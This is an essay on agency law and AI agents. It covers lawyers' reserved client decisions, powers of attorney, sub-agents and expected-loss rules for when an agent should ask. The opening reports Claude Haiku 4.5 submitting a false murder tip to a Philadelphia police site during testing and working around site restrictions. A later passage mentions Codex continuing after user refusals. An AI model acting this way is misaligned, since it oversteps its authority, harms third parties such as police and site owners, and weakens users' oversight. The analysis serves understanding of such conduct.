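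Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, and Claude filled in its form to indicate that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates to October 7. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

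Claude was able to submit the form, and the assignment, read literally, arguably covered it, because sending a tip is a task that someone can perform on that page. But Claude had no actual authority to send the tip, because a reasonable assistant would have realised that a company testing its software does not want to give the police false information about a murder. Such an assistant could have chosen a harmless task or stopped before submitting the form.

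Anthropic could instruct Claude to collect information, but only the people who controlled the restricted data could waive the token or the fee. An AI agent's principal can't authorise it to ignore somebody else's rights, so an act may be wrong even if the principal wants it.

According to Fortune, Anthropic described most of the behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Some persistence is useful. An assistant who finds the stationery cupboard locked may try the one next to it, but shouldn't pick the lock, because the lock is a sign of what its owner wants. Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The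 change in training is meant to improve Claude's judgement about what it may do. Cutting off access prevents Claude from using the live web during those evaluations, even for harmless tasks.

### Refusals, new instructions and revocation

A refusal is also an instruction, though often an ambiguous one. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while using it to find a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt it had found a way around the refusals.

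Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent that continues after a refusal isn't always violating it, since the agent may have found an acceptable alternative. A user who refuses access to a password file might mean only that the agent must not open that file, or that it must not attempt anything requiring a password. The researchers recommend that tools let users specify which they mean.

Under the reasonable-belief test, a refusal reduces the agent's authority from then on, by an amount that depends on the user's likely reason for refusing. If the user refused because it was the wrong file, the agent can look for the right one. If the user wanted to keep the passwords in it secret, finding them elsewhere is what the user was trying to prevent. An agent that can't tell which reason applies can ask the user, which the assistant with the document could not do.

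Because the test applies at the time of acting, new instructions affect later acts but not earlier ones. Suppose the manager rings the assistant and sets a limit of $100 on the courier. A $150 payment made before the call was authorised, but one made afterwards would not be. Authority can also end without a message. Under the Restatement, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. If the bicycle shop burns down, the agent should stop ordering inner tubes even if nobody has told it to.

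It is usually clear whether a human agent has received a new instruction. But if a user types "stop buying" while an AI agent is halfway through a series of actions, the software may not pass the message to the model until the next step. On long tasks, some systems also summarise earlier work to fit the amount of text a model can handle, and the summary can omit a limit the user set on the first day. The user has still given that instruction, and it would be unfair to treat its omission as a change of mind.

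With software, withdrawing authority and withdrawing permission are separate steps. If an owner writes "don't order anything else", the agent no longer has authority to buy, but the saved card still works. Cancelling the card without explanation stops the agent from using it, but a persistent agent may look for another way to pay. Doing both is safer, although neither cancels a contract the agent has already made, and outsiders who haven't heard of the change may still be entitled to rely on the agent.

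### Sub-agents

Some AI agents divide a task among other AI agents, which developers call sub-agents. In agency law, an agent needs the principal's express or implied authority to appoint a sub-agent, and it cannot pass on more authority than it has. If the bicycle shop's agent isn't authorised to sign a year-long contract, it can't authorise a sub-agent to sign one.

An agent can easily break this rule by copying its own instruction to sub-agents. Suppose the owner limits the agent's total spending to $2,000, and the agent starts four sub-agents to deal with four suppliers, telling each not to spend more than $2,000. All four could obey and still spend $8,000 between them. To stay within the limit, the agent would have to divide the $2,000 among them or make them draw on a shared balance.

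The purpose of a task can also get lost as agents pass it on. "Keep inner tubes in stock" might reach a sub-agent as "get the lowest price per tube", which could make buying a year's supply look like an excellent result. Whether the sub-agent had authority depends on what the owner told the first agent, because a mistake in passing on an instruction doesn't expand what the owner authorised.

Developers can enforce part of the rule by issuing each sub-agent a token with a narrower scope than that of the agent that started it. Without this, an agent that can't delete files might ask a sub-agent with wider permissions to delete them. Programmers call this the confused deputy problem, because a program with more power misuses it on behalf of one with less. The system that issues the tokens also needs to keep track of them, because sub-agents with separate tokens can carry on ordering after the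 owner cancels the first agent's token.

Principals may have little idea that any of this is happening. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that when several agents work at once, "you can't really perceive" what the sub-agents are doing or what instructions they are using. A principal in that position can't correct a garbled instruction and may not know which sub-agents to stop.

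## Decisions that lawyers and other representatives must leave to the principal

Even a broad instruction leaves some decisions to the principal. A client who tells a lawyer to "handle the lawsuit" hasn't authorised the lawyer to accept whatever settlement the other side offers. Someone who signs a power of attorney over all their property hasn't necessarily authorised the holder to give any of it away.

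The professional rules for lawyers specify in unusual detail which decisions belong to the client. Law is also a hard test of the idea that some decisions should be left to the principal, because people hire lawyers for their greater knowledge, and the lawyer is often right about what would serve the client best.

### What Rule 1.2(a) leaves to the client

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which states adopt, often with changes. Rule 1.2(a), as printed in the ABA's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to "abide by a client's decisions concerning the objectives of representation" and to consult the client about how to pursue them. The lawyer may also do whatever the client has impliedly authorised.

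Under the rule, the client also decides whether to settle. In a criminal case, the client decides, after consulting the lawyer, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

Suppose a cyclist sues a driver over a broken leg. The cyclist decides whether the goal is money, an apology or a public finding of fault, and the lawyer works out how to get it. According to the official comments in the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*, clients normally defer to lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on harm to other people. The cyclist's lawyer would therefore choose which doctor to call as a witness, but should ask before hiring a $20,000 accident expert or harshly cross-examining the cyclist's neighbour. Those two decisions are also about means, but they affect the cyclist's finances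 and relationship with the neighbour.

The rule doesn't determine whose decision prevails if lawyer and client disagree about means. They are supposed to look for a solution together. If that fails, the client can dismiss the lawyer, and the lawyer can withdraw if the disagreement is fundamental.

Lawyers don't always have to consult the client before acting. Under the ABA's comment on Rule 1.4, which covers communication with clients, this depends on how important the action is and whether consulting is feasible, so a lawyer in the middle of a trial may have to act at once. A Washington State guide to the rule, *RPC 1.2*, is stricter. It says a lawyer must consult the client before acting on any question of means, which, taken literally, would include every objection.

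The D.C. Bar, which regulates lawyers in Washington, D.C., acknowledges in its comments that a clear distinction between objectives and means "sometimes cannot be drawn". The ABA's earlier code of 1969 used a test based on consequences instead. It let lawyers decide alone only where the decision did not affect the merits of the case or substantially prejudice the client's rights.

The four named decisions are clearer than either test, but they are not a complete list. The New Hampshire courts' *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* omits them from the state's rule. According to the accompanying comment, they are "by no means exclusive", and other decisions will bind the lawyer depending on the facts.

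### Which reserved decisions a client can hand over

Section 22 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers reserves the same four decisions for the client, along with whether to appeal and any "comparable decisions". It also specifies whether the client can let the lawyer make these decisions, which Rule 1.2(a) leaves open.

A client can authorize a lawyer in advance to accept a settlement. *Unsettling Questions Regarding Lawyer Civil Claim Settlement Authority* (Parness and Bartlett, 1999) quotes a draft section that lets the lawyer decide once the client has "validly authorized the lawyer to make the particular decision". For example, the client could tell the lawyer to accept any offer above $80,000.

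A client's general authorisation to settle isn't enough. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 760* (2003) allows lawyers to include a power of attorney to settle in the retainer agreement, the contract that a client signs when hiring them, as long as the client can revoke it. But a client usually signs this agreement before the lawyer has looked into the facts, so neither of them can know what a good settlement would be. The opinion therefore requires the lawyer to discuss the merits of the case with the client, and learn which terms the client would accept, before using the power. Otherwise the lawyer has to submit the offer to the client for approval.

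An authorisation can also become outdated. Under the comments published by the Minnesota Legislature, a lawyer may rely on advance permission only if circumstances have not materially changed. If the cyclist set the $80,000 figure before learning that the leg would never fully heal, the lawyer should ask again.

A guilty plea is a non-delegable decision, unlike settlement, which is reserved to the client but delegable. Section 22 doesn't let clients delegate a decision when other law requires their personal participation or approval, and criminal procedure requires it for a plea. Parness and Bartlett cite *Boykin v. Alabama*, a 1969 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge must question the defendant on the record and be satisfied that the defendant understands the plea and its consequences. A lawyer can recommend a plea and negotiate its terms, but can't choose it for the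 client, even if the client would rather not think about it.

Not everyone agrees that clients can delegate settlement decisions. A Connecticut practice guide, *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, says that clients ordinarily can't delegate any of their reserved decisions. Connecticut makes an exception when an insurer has a contractual duty to defend the client and pay the claim, and treats the client as having agreed to any settlement within the policy's limits. Insurance lawyers had asked for this because they often had to file papers before they could locate their clients. The exception is easy to defend when the insurer is spending its own money and, as the guide notes, most insured people don't object.

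Under section 22, a client can also take back settlement authority at any time, even if the contract with the lawyer says otherwise. A California appeals court applied the same principle in *Amjadi v. Brown* in 2021. Sayedeh Amjadi had sued over a car accident and signed a fee agreement that let her lawyers accept a settlement at their "sole discretion" if they believed in good faith that it was reasonable. The ABA Journal's *Agreement giving lawyers 'sole discretion' to settle client's case violates ethics rules* reports that she and her lawyers fell out, and the trial judge refused to let the lawyers withdraw. On the morning of trial, one of them accepted $150,000 over her objection. The appeals court overturned the dismissal of her lawsuit and referred three of her former lawyers to the state bar for possible discipline. *Lawyer's Reversal of Fortune*, a law firm's account of the case,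 quotes the court as concluding that such a clause "violates the Rules of Professional Conduct and is void".

Amjadi's agreement would have been invalid even if $150,000 had been an excellent offer. The same rule applies when the lawyer has only a veto. According to the New York State Bar Association, the comments on section 22 also invalidate a contract that requires both the lawyer and the client to approve any settlement, because the lawyer could then keep a lawsuit going after the client wanted it to stop.

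According to Parness and Bartlett, lawyers often settle civil claims without the client taking part, and sometimes without having received any authority to do so. Such a settlement may still bind the client if the other side had good reason to think the lawyer was authorised.

### What a lawyer can refuse to do

A few decisions stay with the lawyer. Under section 23 of the same Restatement, no contract or instruction can take away a lawyer's authority to do what the lawyer reasonably believes the law or a court order requires, or to refuse to take part in acts the lawyer reasonably believes are unlawful. If the cyclist wants to hide a medical report that a judge has ordered both sides to exchange, the lawyer can still hand it over.

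A lawyer who intends to go against a client's instruction must tell the client. The comments from the Minnesota Legislature require the lawyer to consult the client about the limits on what the lawyer may do, so the client has a chance to give up the plan or find someone else.

Section 23 covers only illegality and legal duties, so a lawyer can't use it merely because they think the client is making a terrible mistake. A right to refuse to do something also doesn't include a right to do the opposite, a point that became important in a murder trial in Louisiana.

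### Three cases on objectives and means

The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled on which decisions belong to the client in criminal appeals and murder trials, where the client stands to lose the most. *Jones v. Barnes* (1983) concerned David Barnes, who was appealing a robbery conviction. He sent his state-appointed lawyer, Michael Melinger, a list of arguments to raise. Melinger rejected most of them, sent Barnes seven points he was considering and asked for suggestions. He argued three of the seven in his brief and also submitted a brief that Barnes had written. Barnes lost and later complained that Melinger should have raised every argument he had asked for.

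The Court ruled against Barnes. He had the right to decide whether to appeal, but the Constitution didn't entitle him to make an appointed lawyer press every nonfrivolous argument. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that good advocates select a few strong points, because a brief that includes every arguable one "runs the risk of burying good arguments".

Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but thought that, as a matter of ethics, a lawyer should give advice and then raise the arguments the client insists on. Justice Brennan dissented. He wrote that lawyers have to make hundreds of quick decisions during a trial, some in seconds, but that there is plenty of time to discuss the contents of an appeal. He added that appointed lawyers can have interests of their own, such as finishing a case quickly when the fee is fixed. Clients who asked for too many arguments might be unwise, he wrote, but the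 Constitution "does not require clients to be wise".

Brennan seems right that a lawyer preparing a written appeal has time to ask the client, so lack of time cannot justify letting the lawyer decide. The majority's rule has to rest instead on the lawyer's greater skill at choosing arguments and on the assumption that the client mainly wants to win.

A client might express no wishes. Nixon, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), had described to the police in detail how he kidnapped and killed his victim. Prosecutors would not accept a sentence less than death. Nixon's lawyer, Corin, decided to admit his client's guilt at the start of the trial and focus on persuading the jury to spare his life. Corin explained this plan to Nixon several times, but Nixon neither approved it nor objected. Nixon stayed away from most of the trial, and the jury recommended death.

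Florida's highest court thought that Corin had in effect entered a guilty plea, which a lawyer can't do when the client has said nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Nixon had kept the rights that a defendant gives up by pleading guilty, because the state still had to prove its case with admissible evidence, and Corin could question its witnesses and object to its photographs. Conceding guilt was a strategic decision, so the lawyer had to explain it to the client. When the client didn't respond, the lawyer could follow any reasonable plan.

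Robert McCoy was charged with murdering his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son. He maintained that corrupt police had killed them while he was out of the state. The evidence against him was overwhelming, so his lawyer, Larry English, planned to admit the killings in the hope of avoiding a death sentence. McCoy was furious when he found out, but English told the jury anyway that his client had "committed three murders". McCoy took the stand to deny it, and the jury sentenced him to death.

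In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to give McCoy a new trial. Justice Ginsburg accepted that his lawyer, English, might have been right about the best way to avoid execution, but McCoy might not have shared that aim. A defendant might care most about not being known as someone who killed his own family, or might prefer a tiny chance of acquittal to a life in prison. Ginsburg called these "choices about what the client's objectives in fact are". Louisiana's highest court had thought that English would have been helping McCoy commit perjury if he had not conceded guilt. Ginsburg replied that English believed McCoy was sincere, and that no ethical rule required a lawyer to confess on a client's behalf.

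Justice Alito, dissenting, pointed out that English had admitted only that McCoy killed the victims, and had argued that McCoy lacked the intent required for first-degree murder. McCoy's new lawyers accepted that English could have discussed only intent and not mentioned who fired the gun. Alito thought that any jury would have understood this silence as an admission, so the supposed violation consisted of one clause in a speech. He also expected the problem to be very rare, since few rational defendants would insist on a hopeless defence and most would change lawyers in time.

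Alito is probably right about what the jury would have inferred, but his argument works best if only the verdict is at stake. McCoy also had an interest in not hearing his own lawyer call him a murderer, and the ruling protects that interest even when doing so doesn't change the outcome.

Corin and English did much the same thing, and the main difference was that McCoy had objected. Lawyers therefore can't classify every decision in advance by its type. Conceding guilt was a matter of strategy while Nixon stayed silent, but would have become a matter of objectives if he had protested. Ginsburg quoted an earlier opinion in which Justice Scalia wrote that a lawyer who acts over the client's objection is no longer the client's agent for that action. The right to object only protects clients who know what their lawyers are about to do, so it mattered that Corin had explained his plan to Nixon.

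### Informed consent

A client can formally make a decision without understanding it. Rule 1.0 defines informed consent as agreement to a proposed course of conduct after the lawyer has adequately explained its material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. According to *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, the ABA took the concept from medicine when it revised its rules at the start of this century.

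The rules don't formally require informed consent for every client decision. The Connecticut guide lists the requirement only in the rules on limiting the scope of a lawyer's work, confidentiality, and conflicts of interest, though it recommends informed consent as the model for all communication with clients. The ABA's rules also require informed consent, in a signed document, when a lawyer settles the claims of several clients together. For an ordinary settlement, Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to pass on an offer promptly, unless the client has already said which terms are acceptable, and to explain enough for the client to make an informed decision.

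The two standards require similar conversations. A lawyer who receives a settlement offer of $150,000 would have to tell the client roughly what a jury might award, how likely the client is to lose, how much of the money would go to fees, and what would happen if the client refused. The lawyer needn't explain the trial strategy in detail, and a client who has settled many lawsuits needs less explanation than one who has no experience of them.

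Under the ABA's comments, a lawyer usually can't treat a client's silence as informed consent, but may infer consent from the conduct of a client who has adequate information. Approval isn't informed consent if the request leaves out important facts, so the bicycle shop's owner could not have given informed consent to the year's contract by approving a single $1,500 payment.

The client must also be able to make the decision. If a client's capacity is impaired, the lawyer has to keep the relationship as normal as possible, but may seek protection for a client who is at risk of harm. Lawyers could easily use this exception to override their clients' decisions if they treated disagreement as a sign of impaired capacity. English told the court several times that McCoy wasn't competent to stand trial, but the court had found that he was, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on that finding.

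### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney authorises someone, often a relative, to manage the principal's affairs. The legal agent may hold very wide powers, and may keep using them for years after the principal has become too ill to supervise. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many American states have adopted, deals with this by requiring the document to authorise certain acts expressly. General authority to do everything the principal could do doesn't cover those acts.

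Section 201 of the Act lists these acts, which include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who will receive a life insurance payout or retirement account, and delegating the agent's authority. In the Act's standard form, the principal must initial each power separately to grant it, below a warning that these powers could significantly reduce their property or change who receives it when they die.

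Most of the listed acts transfer wealth to other people and give the principal nothing in return. Selling a house can involve much more money than a gift, but the principal receives the proceeds. The agent may also be among those who benefit. Even an agent who has been expressly granted these powers can't use them to give themselves the principal's property, unless they are the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant or the document provides otherwise. An agent with general authority to make gifts can give each person no more per year than the federal gift-tax exclusion.

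Delegation is on the list for a different reason. The principal chose to trust a particular person and may never have met the substitute.

A lawyer can normally call the client before accepting a settlement, but the holder of a power of attorney may be acting for someone who can no longer respond or revoke the authority. The Act therefore applies its safeguard when the principal signs, which makes the principal consider gifts in general long before anyone proposes a particular one.

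### Decisions nobody can make for someone else

Some people lose the ability to make decisions without having appointed anyone to decide for them. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows others to make many decisions in their best interests, including serious ones such as whether to have major surgery or move into a care home. Under the Act, making an unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone lacks capacity.

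Nobody may use the Act to consent for another person to marriage, a civil partnership or sexual relations, or to vote for them in a public election or referendum. If the person can't consent to a marriage, the marriage doesn't take place, even if the family is sure it would make the person happy.

The exclusions don't depend on how serious the consequences are. A doctor may decide on an operation that could kill the patient, but not even a close relative may decide how the patient votes, though a single vote hardly ever changes an election. Part of the reason is that someone has to decide about the operation, because doing nothing is also a medical choice, whereas a vote can go uncast. The Act takes a middle course on refusing life-sustaining treatment. Someone who holds a lasting power of attorney, the English document for such decisions, can refuse it only if the document expressly authorizes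 them to.

Agency law also bars people with full capacity from delegating certain acts. Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent's performance of such an act doesn't count as the principal's. Typical examples are voting in a public election and swearing to what one saw. A contract can also make an act non-delegable, so a famous painter who has agreed to paint a portrait can't send an assistant to do it.

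In many of these cases, the law reserves the choice for the principal but allows others to help carry it out. For example, in most American states, another person can sign a will for someone who is too weak to hold a pen, as long as the person making the will is present and directs the signing.

Legal systems also differ on which decisions a representative must leave to the principal. In the United States, an agent under a power of attorney generally can't make a will for the principal. In England, the Court of Protection can authorise a will for a person who lacks capacity, but the Mental Capacity Act doesn't let the court give that power to a deputy, the person it appoints to run someone's affairs from day to day.

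### Two reasons for reserving a decision

A decision on these lists may be reserved for the principal because a mistake would be serious, or because the choice is the person's own, whatever the consequences. Many decisions are reserved for both reasons, but one can apply without the other.

| Decision | Could a mistake be costly? | Is the choice personal? | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which arguments to raise on appeal | Yes, the client may stay in prison | Seldom | The lawyer, after consulting the client |
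| Settling a claim for damages | Yes | Partly, since people differ about risk and about what the lawsuit is for | The client, or the lawyer on terms the client has indicated |
| Giving away the principal's property | Yes | Partly | The principal, or an agent with an express grant |
| Pleading guilty | Yes | Yes | The defendant in person |
| Voting in a public election | Hardly ever | Yes | The voter |

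High stakes aren't enough to require that a decision be left to the principal. Choosing the wrong arguments on appeal could keep an innocent person in prison, but the Court left that choice to the lawyer, who is more likely to choose well. Some decisions, such as how to vote, must be left to the principal even when the stakes are low.

A defendant who complains about a lawyer's mistake ordinarily has to show that it harmed the result. The U.S. Supreme Court did not require this of McCoy, because the violation was complete once the trial court let English take over a decision that belonged to his client, whether or not English's plan was the best one available.

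Preventing serious mistakes is only part of the reason for leaving personal choices to the principal. It explains much of the law on settlement, where clients can state their terms and leave the rest to the lawyer. The client decides because only the client knows how bad an outcome such as prison or disgrace would be, so a representative who knew the client's preferences perfectly could decide equally well. But marriage and voting are reserved to the person even when someone else has that knowledge. A husband may know exactly how his wife would have voted, but he still can't legally vote for her once she has lost the capacity to do it herself.

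The representative's competence therefore matters for only one of the two concerns. As an agent becomes more reliable, or its mistakes become easier to undo, a principal has less reason to reserve decisions only because a mistake would be harmful. But greater skill would not entitle English to decide what McCoy wanted from his trial.

Businesses have fewer personal choices than people do. For the owner of the bicycle shop, buying a year's supply of inner tubes is a matter of money and storage space. The owner could let an agent sign such contracts up to a stated length and total cost, much as a client can let a lawyer settle within a range. But the owner should be the one to decide whether to stop selling bicycles and open a café, even if the café was certain to earn more.

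## Which decisions AI agents should leave to their principals

An AI agent should leave a decision to its principal if a wrong guess would probably do more harm than stopping to ask. Some choices belong to the principal even when the agent would choose well. An agent should also never extend its own powers without approval, no matter how much that would help with the task.

Companies and governments usually rely on more specific criteria, such as whether an action is irreversible or how much money it involves. Each criterion works well for some decisions but also covers others that nobody would want to be asked about.

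### Money, contracts and lost files

Irreversibility is a common criterion for requiring approval, but it covers some trivial actions and misses some harmful ones. It suits an agent that is about to permanently delete a family's photographs, because a few seconds of the owner's attention could save something that money can't replace. However, it also applies to a thank-you email, which can't be unsent. Reversible actions can do damage before anyone reverses them. If an agent lists a $900 bicycle at $90, the shop can correct the price in a minute, but ten customers may already have bought one.

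It also matters who would have to undo an action. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks actions that a model can easily undo itself above ones that the user would have to undo. A purchase may be refundable, for example, but getting the refund could take the user an afternoon on the phone.

An agent should judge the size of a commitment against what its principal normally spends and has already agreed to, and it should count the whole commitment, including later instalments. If the owner of a bicycle shop has only ever paid for orders below $600, an $18,000 contract needs the owner's approval. The same owner may pay $4,000 in rent every month and would find a question about that a nuisance. A $9 subscription could deserve a question more than the rent does, if the owner never wanted it and might not notice it for years.

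An agent can create a serious legal obligation without spending any money, for example by guaranteeing a friend's loan in its principal's name. But every purchase is a contract, so an agent that asked about each new obligation would need approval for everything it bought. It makes more sense to ask about obligations that continue after the goods have arrived and the buyer has paid, such as a year of deliveries or a promise not to work for a competitor. This distinction isn't clean, because even ordinary terms of sale in the United States often commit the buyer to private arbitration of any dispute.

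### Other people and private information

Decisions that affect other people are harder to assess because the principal may not be the one harmed by a mistake. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a company called X0PA whose agents assess and rank job applicants. Recruiters and hiring managers still make the shortlisting and final selection decisions. Requiring approval is sensible here, since a rejected applicant may lose a career opportunity because the software misread an unusual CV. But few people would expect an agent to ask before booking the last table in a restaurant, even though that also affects somebody else.

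Requiring approval also protects the principal more than the people affected by the decision. An employer who doesn't want to hire older people would approve a shortlist that excluded them. Approval makes a particular human answerable for the shortlist, but the applicants still need a law against discrimination.

An agent has a strong reason to stop before disclosing private information to an unknown recipient. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gives the model their income and Social Security number and asks whether they qualify for a tax credit. A web page offers an instant answer to anyone who puts both numbers into a web address. OpenAI wants the model to ignore the offer and look for official guidance. The model doesn't need to ask the user anything, because it can finish the task without disclosing the numbers.

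Booking a flight means giving the airline a name, a date of birth and perhaps a passport number, and someone who asks for the flight has already agreed to that. The agent should ask for approval before sharing information with a recipient the principal wouldn't expect, or before sharing details the task doesn't require, such as the passenger's salary.

### Personal choices and the agent's own powers

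Some choices express what the principal cares about. OpenAI gives the example of a user having difficulties with a colleague. The model can suggest what to say, but it must never message the colleague on its own to resolve the problem. Even a tactful message would take away the user's choice of whether to make peace and on what terms.

This criterion is difficult to apply because small choices are personal too. Choosing a birthday card for one's mother is personal, yet many people are happy to let an assistant do it, while others would be embarrassed if she found out. An agent can't infer its principal's preference from the type of action, so the principal has to state it.

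An agent should leave changes to its own limits, access and monitoring to its principal, because one unapproved change removes protection from many later decisions. If an agent raises its own spending limit from $2,000 to $5,000, for example, later purchases between those amounts no longer need approval. Giving itself access to another mailbox or switching off its activity log creates the same problem. OpenAI forbids its models to acquire resources, start sub-agents, modify themselves, hack or deceive unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises it.

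A ban on new powers would stop useful work if it were read too broadly. A coding agent gains a new ability whenever it installs free software, and few programmers would want to approve every installation. The agent should be able to use ordinary tools within its existing limits but not change those limits itself, though it can ask for wider ones. OpenAI tells its models to seek approval when a broader scope would substantially improve the result.

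### When a question is worth its cost

If a decision needs approval only because a mistake would be harmful, the agent can compare the expected harm with the delay and interruption that asking would cause.

Let p be the chance that the principal, properly informed, would refuse the action, and L the loss that nobody could undo afterwards. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, there is a chance d that the question catches the error, which reduces the expected loss to p × (1 − d) × L. But the interruption has its own cost, c. Asking is therefore cheaper when

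p × d × L > c

For the year's supply of inner tubes, suppose there is a 10% chance that the shop owner would refuse the contract and a 60% chance that a question would reveal the problem. These probabilities are invented. The unwanted tubes cost $12,000, so asking saves an expected 0.10 × 0.6 × $12,000 = $720. If answering takes five minutes and the owner's time is worth $60 an hour, the question costs $5, so the agent should ask.

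Suppose the agent wants to place a small order that the shop could return for $4 in postage, and there is a 5% chance the owner would refuse it. The expected saving from asking first is 0.05 × 0.6 × $4 = $0.12, so the agent should place the order without asking.

The probabilities are guesses, but neither answer depends on their being exact. With the other figures unchanged, asking about the contract would be worthwhile unless the chance of refusal was below about 0.07%. Asking about the small order wouldn't be worthwhile even if the owner was certain to refuse it, because 0.6 × $4 is only $2.40. The $12,000 could also be too high, since the shop might resell some of the tubes or use them the following year. If it recovered half the money, the expected saving would still be $360.

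Estimating p is the weakest part of the method, because an agent that has misunderstood an instruction will usually estimate that the principal would approve. OpenAI mentions a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. A model that interpreted the request that way might estimate almost no chance of a refusal. For large losses, the provider should therefore set a minimum p that the agent can't lower. With a minimum of 1%, the expected saving on the inner-tube contract would be $72, still far more than $5.

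Asking the principal delays the decision, which can be expensive. If a pipe bursts while the owner is on a plane, waiting for an answer could cost thousands of dollars, so an agent that manages the building should call a $400 plumber without asking. Needless questions may also make the principal less attentive. If a month of them lowered the owner's chance of catching a bad contract from 60% to 50%, the expected loss on the inner-tube contract alone would rise by 0.10 × 0.1 × $12,000 = $120. Only experiments with real users can show how large this effect is.

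An agent should also add up the stakes of related decisions. Suppose it is about to delete 2,000 old promotional emails. Each has a 1% chance of being one the user wants to keep, and deleting a wanted email loses the user $1. Asking about a single email would save less than a cent on average, but asking about all 2,000 at once has an expected saving of $12. One question about the whole batch is therefore worth asking if the user can review the batch reasonably well.

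The agent can often do better by reducing the loss. In a similar example from OpenAI, the model offers to archive promotional emails, so that the user can recover any it removed by mistake, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them. Archiving brings the loss close to zero, so the agent has little reason to ask about those emails.

### Thresholds in engineering guides

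Engineers often prefer thresholds to estimates of loss. In the simplest version, an agent stops if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. *Autonomy Governance*, part of a guide for developers, also requires an agent to stop if its tools return inconsistent results, if it needs permissions outside its scope, or if it suspects that someone has planted instructions in what it is reading. Once it has used up its budget, it has to ask for help or put the task aside.

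*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a related design that classifies actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The software blocks actions on a "deny" list and lets through those on an "allow" list. It asks a person about everything else, including actions nobody anticipated.

A simple threshold rule and the expected-loss rule often but not always give the same result. In the table, the agent is confident about every decision, its budget is $2,000 per order, and asking a question costs $5.

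| Decision | Threshold rule | Expected-loss rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the $18,000 contract for inner tubes | Ask, because the contract is over budget and binding | Ask: 0.10 × 0.6 × $12,000 = $720 |
| Place a small order that costs $4 to return | Act | Act: 0.05 × 0.6 × $4 = $0.12 |
| Send a supplier a thank-you email | Ask, because nobody can unsend it | Act: 0.01 × 0.6 × $10 = $0.06 |
| Order $1,900 of tyres, returnable for a 20% fee | Act, because the order is within budget and returnable | Ask: 0.10 × 0.6 × $380 = $22.80 |

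The expected-loss rule gives better answers for the email and the tyres, but thresholds are more practical. Ordinary software can enforce a budget without estimating what the owner would think, and the owner can predict when the agent will ask questions. A confidence threshold lacks these advantages because it depends on the agent's estimate of its own accuracy. A sensible provider would use expected losses to set the thresholds, for instance by exempting short replies to known contacts and treating a large return fee as an irreversible loss.

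### Choices that the rules miss

Suppose a woman's brother writes to her after two years of silence and asks to meet. The AI agent that manages her email has read their correspondence and correctly estimates a 99% chance that she would say yes. Even if an unwanted acceptance would cause her distress worth $500, the calculation gives 0.01 × 0.6 × $500 = $3, less than the $5 cost of a question. A threshold rule would probably allow the reply too, because the agent is confident, the reply costs nothing and she could still cancel the meeting. She might still be appalled to learn that software had decided whether she would reconcile with her brother.

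A larger L would change this answer but wouldn't fix the reasoning. The calculation multiplies L by the chance that she would refuse, so it counts a loss only if the agent guesses wrong. But her complaint would be just as strong if the agent guessed right, as McCoy's was even though his lawyer may have had the better plan.

A designer could add a value V for making the choice oneself, so that the agent asks when p × d × L + V > c. But only the woman can say how much she values making the choice herself. If she says she values it very highly for letters from her family, she has reserved those letters for herself, and the agent should ask about them whatever the other terms are.

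### Instructions and lists in late 2026

OpenAI relies more on a scope that the user and the model agree on before work begins than on a list of reserved decisions. The scope covers which goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop to ask. The model must stay within the scope even if an action outside it seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope has a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new scope.

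In OpenAI's example, a user asks a model to arrange a business trip to London and gives the dates, the departure airport and the area for the hotel. The model replies with a plan that includes non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings, and asks whether this is right. It asks this one question instead of separate ones about the flights, the hotel and the transfers. But the user never mentioned $4,000. If they approve the plan without noticing the figure, they give the model permission to spend up to an amount it guessed.

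The same document tells models to minimise "expected irreversible costs" when a user's goals are unclear, which is close to the expected-loss rule. It also warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the principles for agents to September 2025 and list no changes to them in the December 2025 or August 2026 updates. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

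OpenAI's products add their own checks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes how an earlier computer-using agent refuses high-risk tasks and asks for confirmation before critical actions. OpenAI's *Release Notes* tell customers who buy through its Wallet to check the merchant's confirmation too, because approval alone doesn't confirm an order. Under OpenAI's instructions, developers who connect the models to their own systems have to enforce limits and apply permission rules themselves.

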